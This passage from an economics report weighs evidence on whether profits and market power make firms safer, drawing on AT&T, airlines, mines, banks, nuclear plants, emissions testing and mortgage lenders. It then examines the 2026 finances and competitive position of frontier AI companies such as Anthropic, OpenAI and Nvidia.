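The FCC adopted a certification programme in 1975, and after the last court challenge failed in 1977, customers could plug in certified equipment from any company. Americans then connected millions of answering machines, fax machines and modems without the widespread damage AT&T had warned about. The standards kept out the worst equipment, so this doesn't prove that AT&T was wrong about untested equipment. A public standard protected the network without letting AT&T choose its competitors, and the same remedy is worth considering when an AI company warns that rivals' models are unsafe.

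### The 1976 bill

By the mid-1970s AT&T also faced competition in long-distance calls from companies such as MCI, and a new government lawsuit that sought to break it up. Its chairman, John deButts, turned to Congress. History of Computer Communications quotes him as saying that the appeal "may be the most important public affairs effort we have ever undertaken".

The Consumer Communications Reform Act, which opponents called the Bell Bill, appeared in March 1976. It would have halted the new competition in long-distance service and let AT&T buy the companies it forced out of business, according to Reason's *Playing Monopoly…For Real*, a hostile account in a libertarian magazine. It would also have moved control over customers' equipment from the FCC to the states, whose regulators were more sympathetic to AT&T.

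In a briefing paper now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the telephone industry argued that Americans had better and cheaper service than people in any other country, and that the FCC was dismantling it piece by piece. A White House file from May 1976, also at the library, shows that the lobbyist Charls Walker requested a meeting about the bill for himself and industry representatives. A statistics sheet in the file lists 1.12 million telephone company employees and 3.8 million shareholders. In terms of Olson's theory of collective action, AT&T had the advantages of both a small group and a large one, because it could pay for a campaign by itself and had employees or shareholders in every congressional district.

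Nearly 200 members of Congress sponsored the bill or a version of it, but it never came to a vote. Its main Senate sponsor, Vance Hartke, lost his seat that November. Supporters introduced the bill again in January 1977, as Williams (1977) describes in *Consumer Communications Reform (H.R.8, S.30)*. But the chairman of the House subcommittee on communications preferred to write his own reform, which also failed. AT&T's opponents, who included rival carriers, computer makers and large businesses that wanted more choice, had plenty to lose and were well able to organise.

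AT&T had more success with the Defense Department, which urged the government in 1981 to drop its lawsuit, arguing that the country's defence depended on a single integrated network. The Justice Department continued the case, and AT&T settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, keeping the long-distance network, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs.

### Research after the break-up

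The break-up ended the levy through which the local companies had supported Bell Labs. The National Research Council says that this and growing competition led AT&T to start cutting its long-term research. The cuts weren't immediate. Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in staffing or funding, although he worried about the future stability of the funding. Research and development spending by the former Bell companies rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, which is roughly level after inflation.

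*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that US inventors' telecommunications patents increased by 19% after the break-up, because of companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. The United States probably lost some open-ended research that only a secure monopoly would have funded, but it gained more innovation in telephones than the monopoly had allowed.

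### Did the network become less reliable?

On 15 January 1990, almost half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed for nine hours. AT&T lost more than $60 million in unconnected calls, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*. A switch had restarted after a minor fault, and the messages it sent caused other switches with the same faulty software to restart. The failure spread through AT&T's own equipment and software, so it doesn't support the argument that outsiders were the danger. Callers who knew the access codes for MCI or Sprint could still get through, which wouldn't have been possible under the old monopoly.

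Two outages in June 1991 fit AT&T's old warnings much better. They cut off local service to 8 million people at opposite ends of the country. The local companies had bought the equipment involved from an outside supplier, DSC Communications, which had changed a few lines of software without repeating its full tests. Before the break-up, these companies would probably have bought from Western Electric. But a few months later AT&T had another failure of its own, when a power problem in New York cut off most long-distance calls to and from the city. Air traffic controllers depended on the same lines, and airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights.

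These years can't be properly compared with the monopoly period, because nobody had kept count of outages. Even the FCC hadn't known how often major ones happened, according to *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO surveyed the large telephone companies and found 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that had affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or more. The companies blamed suppliers' errors for only 52 of them, though suppliers may also have caused some of the 198 they blamed on software.

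In February 1992 the FCC began requiring companies to report any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or longer. They had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes and send a full report within 30 days. The FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers. Between April and September 1992, companies reported 54 outages under the original rule. The survey had found 43 of that size in the same months of 1991, and 24 in 1990.

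So large outages were becoming more common, but the break-up may not have been the cause. Companies were replacing old switches with computers and copper with fibre-optic cables, which carried far more calls. One software error or accidentally cut cable could therefore disconnect many more people. A surviving monopoly would have adopted much of the same technology, though perhaps more slowly.

Kuhn used the compulsory reports to study outages from April 1992 to March 1994. He measured each one in customer-minutes, the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage.

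| Cause | Outages | Share of customer-minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded network | 18 | 44% |
| Natural events | 32 | 18% |
| Errors by telephone company staff | 77 | 14% |
| Errors by other people, mostly cut cables | 73 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 2% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% |

Software errors did little damage in these two years, partly because switches could often recover by themselves or route calls around a fault. Technicians also watched the switches day and night and fixed many failures in under an hour. Much of this protection came from decades of design work at Bell, so the network of the early 1990s still benefited from the monopoly's spending.

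Kuhn put the network's availability above 99.999%, which would mean about five minutes of failure a year. But his own totals, spread over the roughly 150 million telephone lines then in use, come to almost an hour per line per year. This overstates the problem, because the reports counted everyone served by an overloaded facility, including people who weren't trying to make a call. Staff errors, hardware and software together account for about 13 minutes of the hour. Even the full hour is well within the local companies' target of 99.93%, which allowed about six hours a year. Competition clearly didn't ruin the network, contrary to AT&T's prediction, but these figures couldn't show a smaller decline in reliability after 1984.

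## Banks, airlines and nuclear plants: statistical tests

AT&T, Merck and Philip Morris differed in too many ways to tell how much of their behaviour came from their profits. Statistical studies get closer to an answer by comparing hundreds or thousands of firms, or the same firm in good and bad years. But most studies measure only one of the two things "high profits" can mean.

Spare cash is money a firm can spend now. Market power is the ability to keep charging well above cost because customers have few alternatives. A firm can have one without the other. The airport coffee stand in the earlier example has market power, but its owner may have no cash left after replacing an espresso machine, while a café in town may have plenty of cash from an investor and no market power.

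Some frontier AI companies have raised billions from investors but compete closely with one another, so evidence about cash and evidence about market power could lead to different conclusions about them.

### Firms short of cash

The most detailed evidence on cash and safety comes from workplace injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, combined US government injury records with company accounts for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies. They looked mainly at debt, because interest payments use up cash and a company that already owes a lot struggles to borrow more. They compared each workplace with itself over time where they had several years of records. When the parent company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, injuries rose by 5.6% the following year, or about two more per 1,000 workers than the usual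 41.

A company might borrow heavily for reasons that also make work more dangerous, such as buying heavy machinery. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore examined three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unconnected with safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies that had foreign profits.

- In 2008 companies whose debts happened to fall due could not easily replace them, because the financial crisis had frozen lending. Injuries rose at those companies.

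- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell sharply. When prices were high, injuries fell at the other businesses that oil producers owned.

In the tax and debt cases, cash changed by about 4% of a company's assets, and injuries changed by 2% to 3%. None of these tests is strong by itself. The oil test used only 19 oil-producing companies, and injury rates at the companies with maturing debts had followed a different trend before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw also found no clear link between a company's cash balance and injuries when they compared each workplace with itself. Still, three unrelated events are unlikely to all give the same misleading answer. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also reports that safety got worse when companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs.

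A plant can be short of money even when its owner isn't. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Federal investigators blamed it partly on cost-cutting, though BP had earned more than $15 billion the year before. A safety team at a rich AI company could face the same problem if managers gave it too small a budget.

Higher earnings can also come with a stronger incentive to rush. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines, which have little influence over the world prices at which they sell. When metal prices rose, injury rates and safety violations rose substantially, even though the mines were earning more. At higher prices, each hour spent on safety meant more lost revenue. When a mine had more cash but its output was no more valuable, injuries fell. Tired or newly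 hired miners may account for some of the rise during price booms, but that would still be a result of the rush to produce.

This is probably the most useful study for the question of AI profits, because it separates the effect of having money from the effect of having a reason to hurry. In the mines, the reason to hurry usually had the larger effect.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a harder test, because accidents are rare and government inspectors already set a minimum standard. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records from 35 US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) predicted its accidents the following year. Using the previous year's margin keeps an accident's own effect on profits out of the comparison. She also allowed for flight length,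 the airline's experience, international routes, Alaskan conditions and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year would have one fewer accident every 40 years. Most accidents in the data killed nobody.

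Good management might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce this pattern even if profit had no effect on safety. But the link between profit and safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. Either management at individual airlines kept changing, or profit itself made some difference.

The link between profits and accidents came mostly from the smaller airlines. The six largest, including American, Delta and United, showed no clear relationship. Rose suggests that large airlines could borrow more easily or that the Federal Aviation Administration watched them more closely. Her accident data weren't strong enough to prove that large and small airlines differed, so she also examined "incidents", hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4%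 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Airlines report many of these incidents themselves, so a careful airline can look less safe because it reports more of them.

Later work has supported the link between profits and safety but found it to be more complicated. Rose cites a study by William Evans of 105 airlines that produced almost the same estimate, though with more uncertainty. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their recent level, according to BYU. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

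An airline just short of its profit target may be able to reach it by cutting maintenance or training, while an airline far below can't and one far above doesn't need to. If so, a modest profit target can harm safety more than a large loss does. But Madsen judged the airlines against their own recent results, and their managers may have had other goals.

These findings are weak evidence about market power, because a profitable airline might have had little competition on its routes or might have bought fuel cheaply. Rose says her data can't separate a shortage of cash from other possible causes, such as risk-taking by airlines close to bankruptcy or a weaker interest in protecting a reputation.

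In 1978 Congress ended the limits on new airlines that Stigler had described and let airlines compete on fares and routes. The change offers a rough test of whether market power affects safety. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards, though the government had kept its safety inspectors.

### Banks with valuable charters

Banks are the classic test of whether market power makes firms careful. The US government insures most deposits, so depositors have little reason to check on their bank. For decades it also charged banks the same rate for this insurance however risky their loans were. Shareholders kept the gains from a bank's risky bets, while the insurer covered much of any large loss. Yet the system worked well for most of its first 50 years, until serious problems began in the early 1980s.

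Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that limits on competition had made a bank's charter, its licence to operate, too valuable to risk. As states loosened their rules on where banks could open branches, charters lost value and banks had less to lose by taking risks. This is the franchise-value argument from the worked example.

Keeley tested whether banks with more valuable charters took less risk, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured a charter's value by how far the bank's market value exceeded its book value. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital to absorb losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits. Uninsured depositors could lose money if a bank failed, so the lower rates suggest they considered these banks safer.

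The main weakness is using the share price to measure the value of a bank's charter. Investors may value a bank highly because it has good managers or a growing local economy, and either could also make it safer. The share price also affects the market value of the bank's capital, so part of the link between charter value and capital may be automatic. The interest rates on uninsured deposits don't have this problem.

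Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and argued that market power can have the opposite effect. A bank with little competition charges borrowers more, which can push them into riskier projects. As an invented example, suppose a business borrows $100 for a year. A safe project would return $112 for certain, while a risky one would return $118 half the time and nothing otherwise.

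| Interest rate | What the business keeps from the safe project | What it keeps on average from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $8 | $7 |
| 8% | $4 | $5 |

A business prefers the safe project if its loan charges 4% interest but the risky one at 8%, because it can default if the project fails. The higher rate gives the bank more profit to protect but also makes its borrowers more likely to default.

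Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that most earlier studies had measured either risk or competition well, but not both. They used one sample of about 2,500 small American banks and another of banks in 134 developing and middle-income countries. Banks in more competitive markets were less likely to fail, and Boyd and colleagues found no evidence of a trade-off between competition and stability. They measured competition by how evenly banks divided the market, which can misjudge how hard banks compete, since two banks in a small town may fight over every customer while ten in a city may all charge the same high rate.

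Spanish data show how much this choice of measure matters. In *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?*, Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) compared the usual measures of market concentration with the Lerner index, which is the price minus the cost of one more unit, divided by the price. A bank that charges 10% on a loan costing it 8% has an index of 0.2. The researchers measured risk mainly by the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying.

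Banks with higher Lerner indices on their loans took less risk, as Keeley would have predicted. Concentration had no effect on risk in a working-paper version, *How does competition impact bank risk-taking?*, but had a curved effect in the published version. The curve fits a theory by Martínez-Miera and Repullo, in which a few more competitors make banks safer but many more make them riskier. In that theory, high interest rates cause more defaults but also bring in more money from borrowers who repay, and either effect can be larger.

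The Spanish results come from a single country, and a bank might have a high index because it is efficient. Still, the results make it hard to argue that concentrated industries are generally safer. The number of frontier AI companies is likewise a poor guide to how much profit each stands to lose.

### Nuclear plants exposed to the market

American nuclear plants went through an unusually clear-cut change in how they earned money. They had belonged to price-regulated utilities, which recovered their costs from customers, much as the Bell System did. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would cut costs at the expense of safety.

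*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that weren't. This removes the effect of anything that changed safety across the whole industry. The safety measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. In an article for general readers, Hausman concluded, slightly more cautiously, that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

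The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells almost $1 million of electricity a day. Under the old system, customers might eventually have covered much of the cost of a long shutdown, but the new owners had to bear it themselves, so preventing small failures became more profitable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept inspectors at every plant, whoever owned it.

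This evidence covers fairly minor problems. No American reactor had a catastrophic accident in these years, and a company that prevents unplanned shutdowns isn't necessarily preventing a meltdown. Its incentive to operate safely could also weaken as a plant approaches closure, because it has fewer years of income left to protect. Hausman notes that American reactors are getting old and that some may struggle to stay profitable.

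The sales suggest that guaranteed income makes owners less careful, since owners took more care when they lost the guarantee. They are weaker evidence that high income does the same, because many of these more careful owners were also earning good profits from the extra electricity.

### When customers want the rule broken

Competition is less reassuring when customers don't want the safety measure. New York requires drivers to have their cars tested for pollution at private garages. A driver usually wants a pass even if the car pollutes heavily, and most of the harm falls on other people. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less.

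Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's competitors within a fifth of a mile and controlled for the make, model, age and mileage of the cars it tested. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, so slightly more than 1% of the cars that should have failed passed. The first competitor probably had about three times that effect. The researchers estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 false passes over the four years.

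Nobody observed the garages cheating, and competitors don't open at random, so the researchers don't claim to have proved that competition caused the extra passes. But several details fit their explanation:

- Garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, didn't pass more of them when there were other garages nearby.

- Competition had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards. A stricter technical rule made it harder to pass those cars by erasing their stored fault codes.

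- Garages in their first year responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. Most new garages closed within two years, so they badly needed customers.

Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a garage could earn far more from their repairs than from the test. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. This enforcement evidently didn't stop the cheating, but the rule for newer cars seems to have made most of it impractical.

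Competition can also punish misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study which found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only where customers had competitors to turn to. This is compatible with competition punishing compliance, since customers can leave a firm for a rival either because they dislike what it did or because they are annoyed that it obeyed the law.

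An AI company may face both kinds of customer. A hospital that buys a chatbot wants it to be accurate and will change supplier if it isn't, while someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for whichever model refuses least.

### Lenders that lobbied before 2008

The studies so far do not cover political spending. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) came closer by testing whether mortgage lenders that lobbied also took more risk before the financial crisis. They matched federal lobbying reports, partly by hand, to the loans of almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas from 1999 to 2007. They then read the bills named in the reports and picked out those that would have affected mortgage lending. The matched lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars lobbying on these bills between 1999 and 2006.

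Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The average loan in the data was 1.97 times the borrower's annual income, and the ratio was 0.15 higher for lenders that lobbied, which is an extra $9,000 of debt for someone earning $60,000. When a lender lobbied more, it also tended to sell more of its loans to investors and expand its lending faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where lobbying lenders had grown quickly.

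Big national lenders might lobby more and lend more for unrelated reasons, so Igan and colleagues controlled for each lender's size, market share and type of customer. They also checked lenders that lobbied only on other financial matters, such as money laundering, and found that these did not make larger loans relative to borrowers' income. When states passed laws against predatory lending, lenders that spent more on federal lobbying cut their loan-to-income ratios more than others did. This suggests that they had been making more of the loans the laws were meant to stop.

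The study can't show that lobbying caused the risky lending. A lender that already made risky loans had more to lose from tighter rules, and so more reason to fight them. It may also have believed the loans were safe. The researchers also report that 93% of the bills to tighten lending rules between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but Congress passes only a few per cent of all bills, so this is weak evidence of the lobbyists' influence.

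Lenders that lobbied were more likely to receive government bailout money, and their shares did unusually well when the bailout was announced, according to Igan and colleagues. Their shares had done unusually badly when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed, so these lenders may have received help because they were in more trouble.

The researchers didn't compare rich lenders with poor ones, so they can't tell whether profit paid for the lobbying. Their results still cast some doubt on the idea that a company with a large political budget is likely to be careful. An AI company's lobbying against a particular rule may be a sign that the rule would restrict something the company already does.

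### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from who bears the loss, what customers want and how well outsiders can check.

| Business | Who bears the loss when something goes wrong | What customers want | Outside checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (Hausman) | The owner, during a shutdown | Reliable electricity | Inspectors at every plant | Exposure to the market did not worsen safety |
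| Airlines (Rose) | Passengers, crew and the airline | Safe flights, but they can't easily compare airlines | Regular federal inspection | Smaller airlines had more accidents when profits were low |
| Metal mines (Charles and colleagues) | Mostly the injured miner | Metal | Inspections every year | High prices increased injuries, while cash alone reduced them |
| Emissions tests (Bennett and colleagues) | People who breathe the air | A pass | Occasional audits | Competition increased false passes |
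| Mortgages (Igan and colleagues) | Borrowers, investors and taxpayers, as well as lenders | A larger loan | Weak rules on risky loans | Lenders that lobbied took more risk |

Nuclear owners had the strongest reason to prevent failures, because even a minor one could stop their income at once. Garages had almost the opposite incentive, since passing a vehicle that should have failed pleased the customer and harmed strangers. Airlines fall in between. Passengers care about safety, but Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that airlines rarely compete over it openly.

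Inspection clearly helps in some of these industries, but money still affects safety. US law requires at least two inspections a year at every surface mine and four at every underground one, yet violations still rose with metal prices. Mine operators may risk a fine when each extra tonne is worth much more.

The mining study also suggests a problem with using an AI company's income to predict how careful it will be. Money from investors can pay for more testing without making an immediate release more valuable. A surge in demand can pay for the same testing, but it also increases the revenue the company loses each week it delays a model. Both make the company richer, but in the mines these two kinds of gain had opposite effects on safety.

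## How large frontier AI profits are and who earns them

Frontier AI companies have gained both from investors, who have given them enormous sums, and from surging demand for their models. Yet the companies that specialise in models have so far made little or no profit. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI models run on, earns the largest profits in the industry. Any rents that Anthropic and OpenAI have to spend are mostly ones that investors expect them to earn later.

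Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a US company must publish before selling shares on the stock market, and on 2 November it added results for July to September. OpenAI is still privately owned, so outsiders depend on journalists obtaining the figures it gives investors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes accounts but doesn't report profit from its AI models separately.

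### What Anthropic earned

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that in early 2025 the company spent $2.51 on computing power for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents, with $5.6 billion of computing costs against $11.6 billion of revenue. The table combines figures from Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and Sacra's investment-research profile, *Anthropic*.

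| | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.6 billion (10% of revenue) | $2.5 billion (15% of revenue) |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion | $2.7 billion |

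An operating profit or loss is what remains after the costs of running the business, including research. Anthropic's adjusted figure excludes the cost of shares given to staff and some charitable donations. Neither uses cash immediately, but both cost shareholders something, so excluding them makes the company's results look better.

The huge net losses come almost entirely from how Anthropic's fundraising is accounted for, rather than from selling AI. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the shares then become five times as valuable. The company now owes shares worth $5 billion, so it reports a $4 billion loss, although it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's net loss would therefore have been smaller if its prospects had got worse.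 Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of its first-half loss to revaluing notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion to agreements to sell more of them.

The operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter is more informative, because it followed a $974 million profit in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones, and recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The high computing costs seem more likely to recur than the donation charge, because a company growing this fast may keep running short of computing power.

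### An 85% gross margin

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's direct cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That gives a gross margin of about 85%, which Palazzolo also reports in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The median gross margin for large drug makers was 76.5%.

As with medicines, the gross margin greatly overstates the rent. Anthropic spends far more on computing power for new models than on answering customers' questions, and it couldn't keep the margin if it stopped, because customers would soon leave for a better model.

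Sales through other companies also inflate the margin. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as a marketing expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $20, and the answers cost $15 to produce. Anthropic's gross margin on the sale is 85%, but it keeps only $65 after paying both costs. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much each marketplace keeps.

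A stricter measure counts all computing power as a cost of sales. In June, before the prospectus came out, Rolfes (2026) used this method in *Anthropic* to project a second-quarter margin of 44%. The published figures give 52% for that quarter and 42% for the next. Sacra cautions that this measure isn't a true gross margin, since it counts spending on future models as a cost.

The stricter measure better shows how much money Anthropic has left for staff, safety work and politics, but the 85% figure is more useful for estimating the cost of caution, such as delaying a model. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If a new model would have raised revenue by 5%, delaying it for four weeks would have cost about $260 million in sales. At an 85% margin, about $220 million of that would have been gross profit, not counting losses from any customers who switched to a rival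 during the delay.

Turning customers away is expensive for the same reason. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of it came from dangerous uses, because a customer can break commercial terms without harming anyone. But the revenue gives Anthropic a financial reason to enforce its rules loosely, much as New York's garages had a reason to pass polluting cars.

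### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including stock pay brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

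The gap in revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This accounting difference can't explain the gap in profit. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI also serves ChatGPT to over a billion people a week, many of whom pay nothing.

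Google, by contrast, can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. Alphabet earned more than $130 billion after tax in 2025, most of it from search and other advertising. It counts sales of Gemini models to businesses as Google Cloud revenue but keeps much of the cost of developing them in a separate central account, so outsiders can't work out whether Gemini makes money. Google was earning rents from search long before Gemini existed, so changes in its AI profits would be a poor predictor of its safety or political spending.

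### Who keeps the profit

AI companies buy or rent chips, usually through cloud companies that own the data centres. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, a gross margin of 74.8% and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. That operating profit is more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

The table's cloud figures come from Amazon's and Alphabet's accounts for the last quarter of 2025. The other rows cover the third quarter of 2026 or, for Nvidia, the closest equivalent quarter.

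| Company | What it mainly sells | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit or loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | $35.6 billion | $12.5 billion | 35% |
| Google Cloud | Cloud computing, office software and AI models | $17.7 billion | $5.3 billion | 30% |
| Anthropic | AI models | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
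| OpenAI | AI models | $10.0 billion | About −$13.5 billion | About −135% |

Much of the cloud companies' profit comes from ordinary computing, such as running websites, and Nvidia's customers use its chips for much more than frontier models. Even so, chips earn by far the most profit, cloud computing earns a healthy profit, and the two specialist model companies lose money.

The likely reason is scarcity. Many companies want advanced chips, few can design a good substitute, and AI companies that can't get enough computing power will pay a lot for more, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Nvidia's position isn't completely safe. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic has agreed to lease about $161 billion of them over five years through the chip company Broadcom, according to Parekh. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall three points next quarter, to 71% or 72%, according to secwatch.observer's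 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That drop could have many causes, and the margin would still be higher than most companies'.

Nvidia has the most money to spare, and returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in one quarter, but the debate over AI profits is mostly about companies that train models. Nvidia doesn't decide how carefully Anthropic tests Claude or when OpenAI releases a model. It has a motive to oppose a law that slowed the building of data centres, because that would reduce its sales, but extra profit at Nvidia doesn't pay for anyone else's safety testing.

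### Market power and competition

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and joining them is expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than most start-ups could ever raise. Customers it already had a year earlier also now spend about nine times as much as they did then.

Rolfes argues that businesses find it hard to leave Anthropic because they build Claude into the systems they use to write, test and approve software. On this view, a rival can overtake Anthropic on a coding test within 6 to 12 months without winning many of Anthropic's customers.

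Anthropic's contracts suggest a weaker hold on its customers. According to Kahn, many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than it earned in the previous three months. Sacra says businesses often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better at a task. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Large customers can also bargain, and the five largest account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

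Prices are falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year. Part of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. The best are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. A business content with last year's abilities can often get them cheaply. The coding company Cursor has built one of its models on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

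Falling prices don't prove that competition is strong, because costs are falling too and even a monopolist usually passes on some of a cost reduction. The discounts are better evidence. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively while its losses exceed its revenue. It may be using investors' money to win customers it hopes to charge more later, so today's competition could still end in market power.

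Customers also pay more for the newest abilities. Anthropic charges $50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) written by Fable 5.1, one of its most capable models, and $10 per million for Sonnet 5.5. Prices are far above direct costs, which would indicate considerable market power by the Lerner index used in the Spanish banking study. But the difference also has to cover the cost of developing the next model.

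Model companies seem to earn high margins only while their models are near the frontier. A drug patent protects sales for years, but an AI company may have only months before a rival or an open-weight model catches up. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI can earn today therefore looks like the winner's prize that makes companies hurry in Gan's model.

Anthropic's prospectus supports this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down most of its work unless the rest of the industry does too. Companies must warn investors about every serious risk in a prospectus, so Anthropic may be exaggerating this one. But it would have less reason to give this warning if its customers couldn't easily switch to a rival.

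### Spending before there are profits

*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That valuation is more than ten times all the money Anthropic had raised by June. By this ratio, which is similar to Keeley's measure for bank charters, investors expect Anthropic to earn very large rents.

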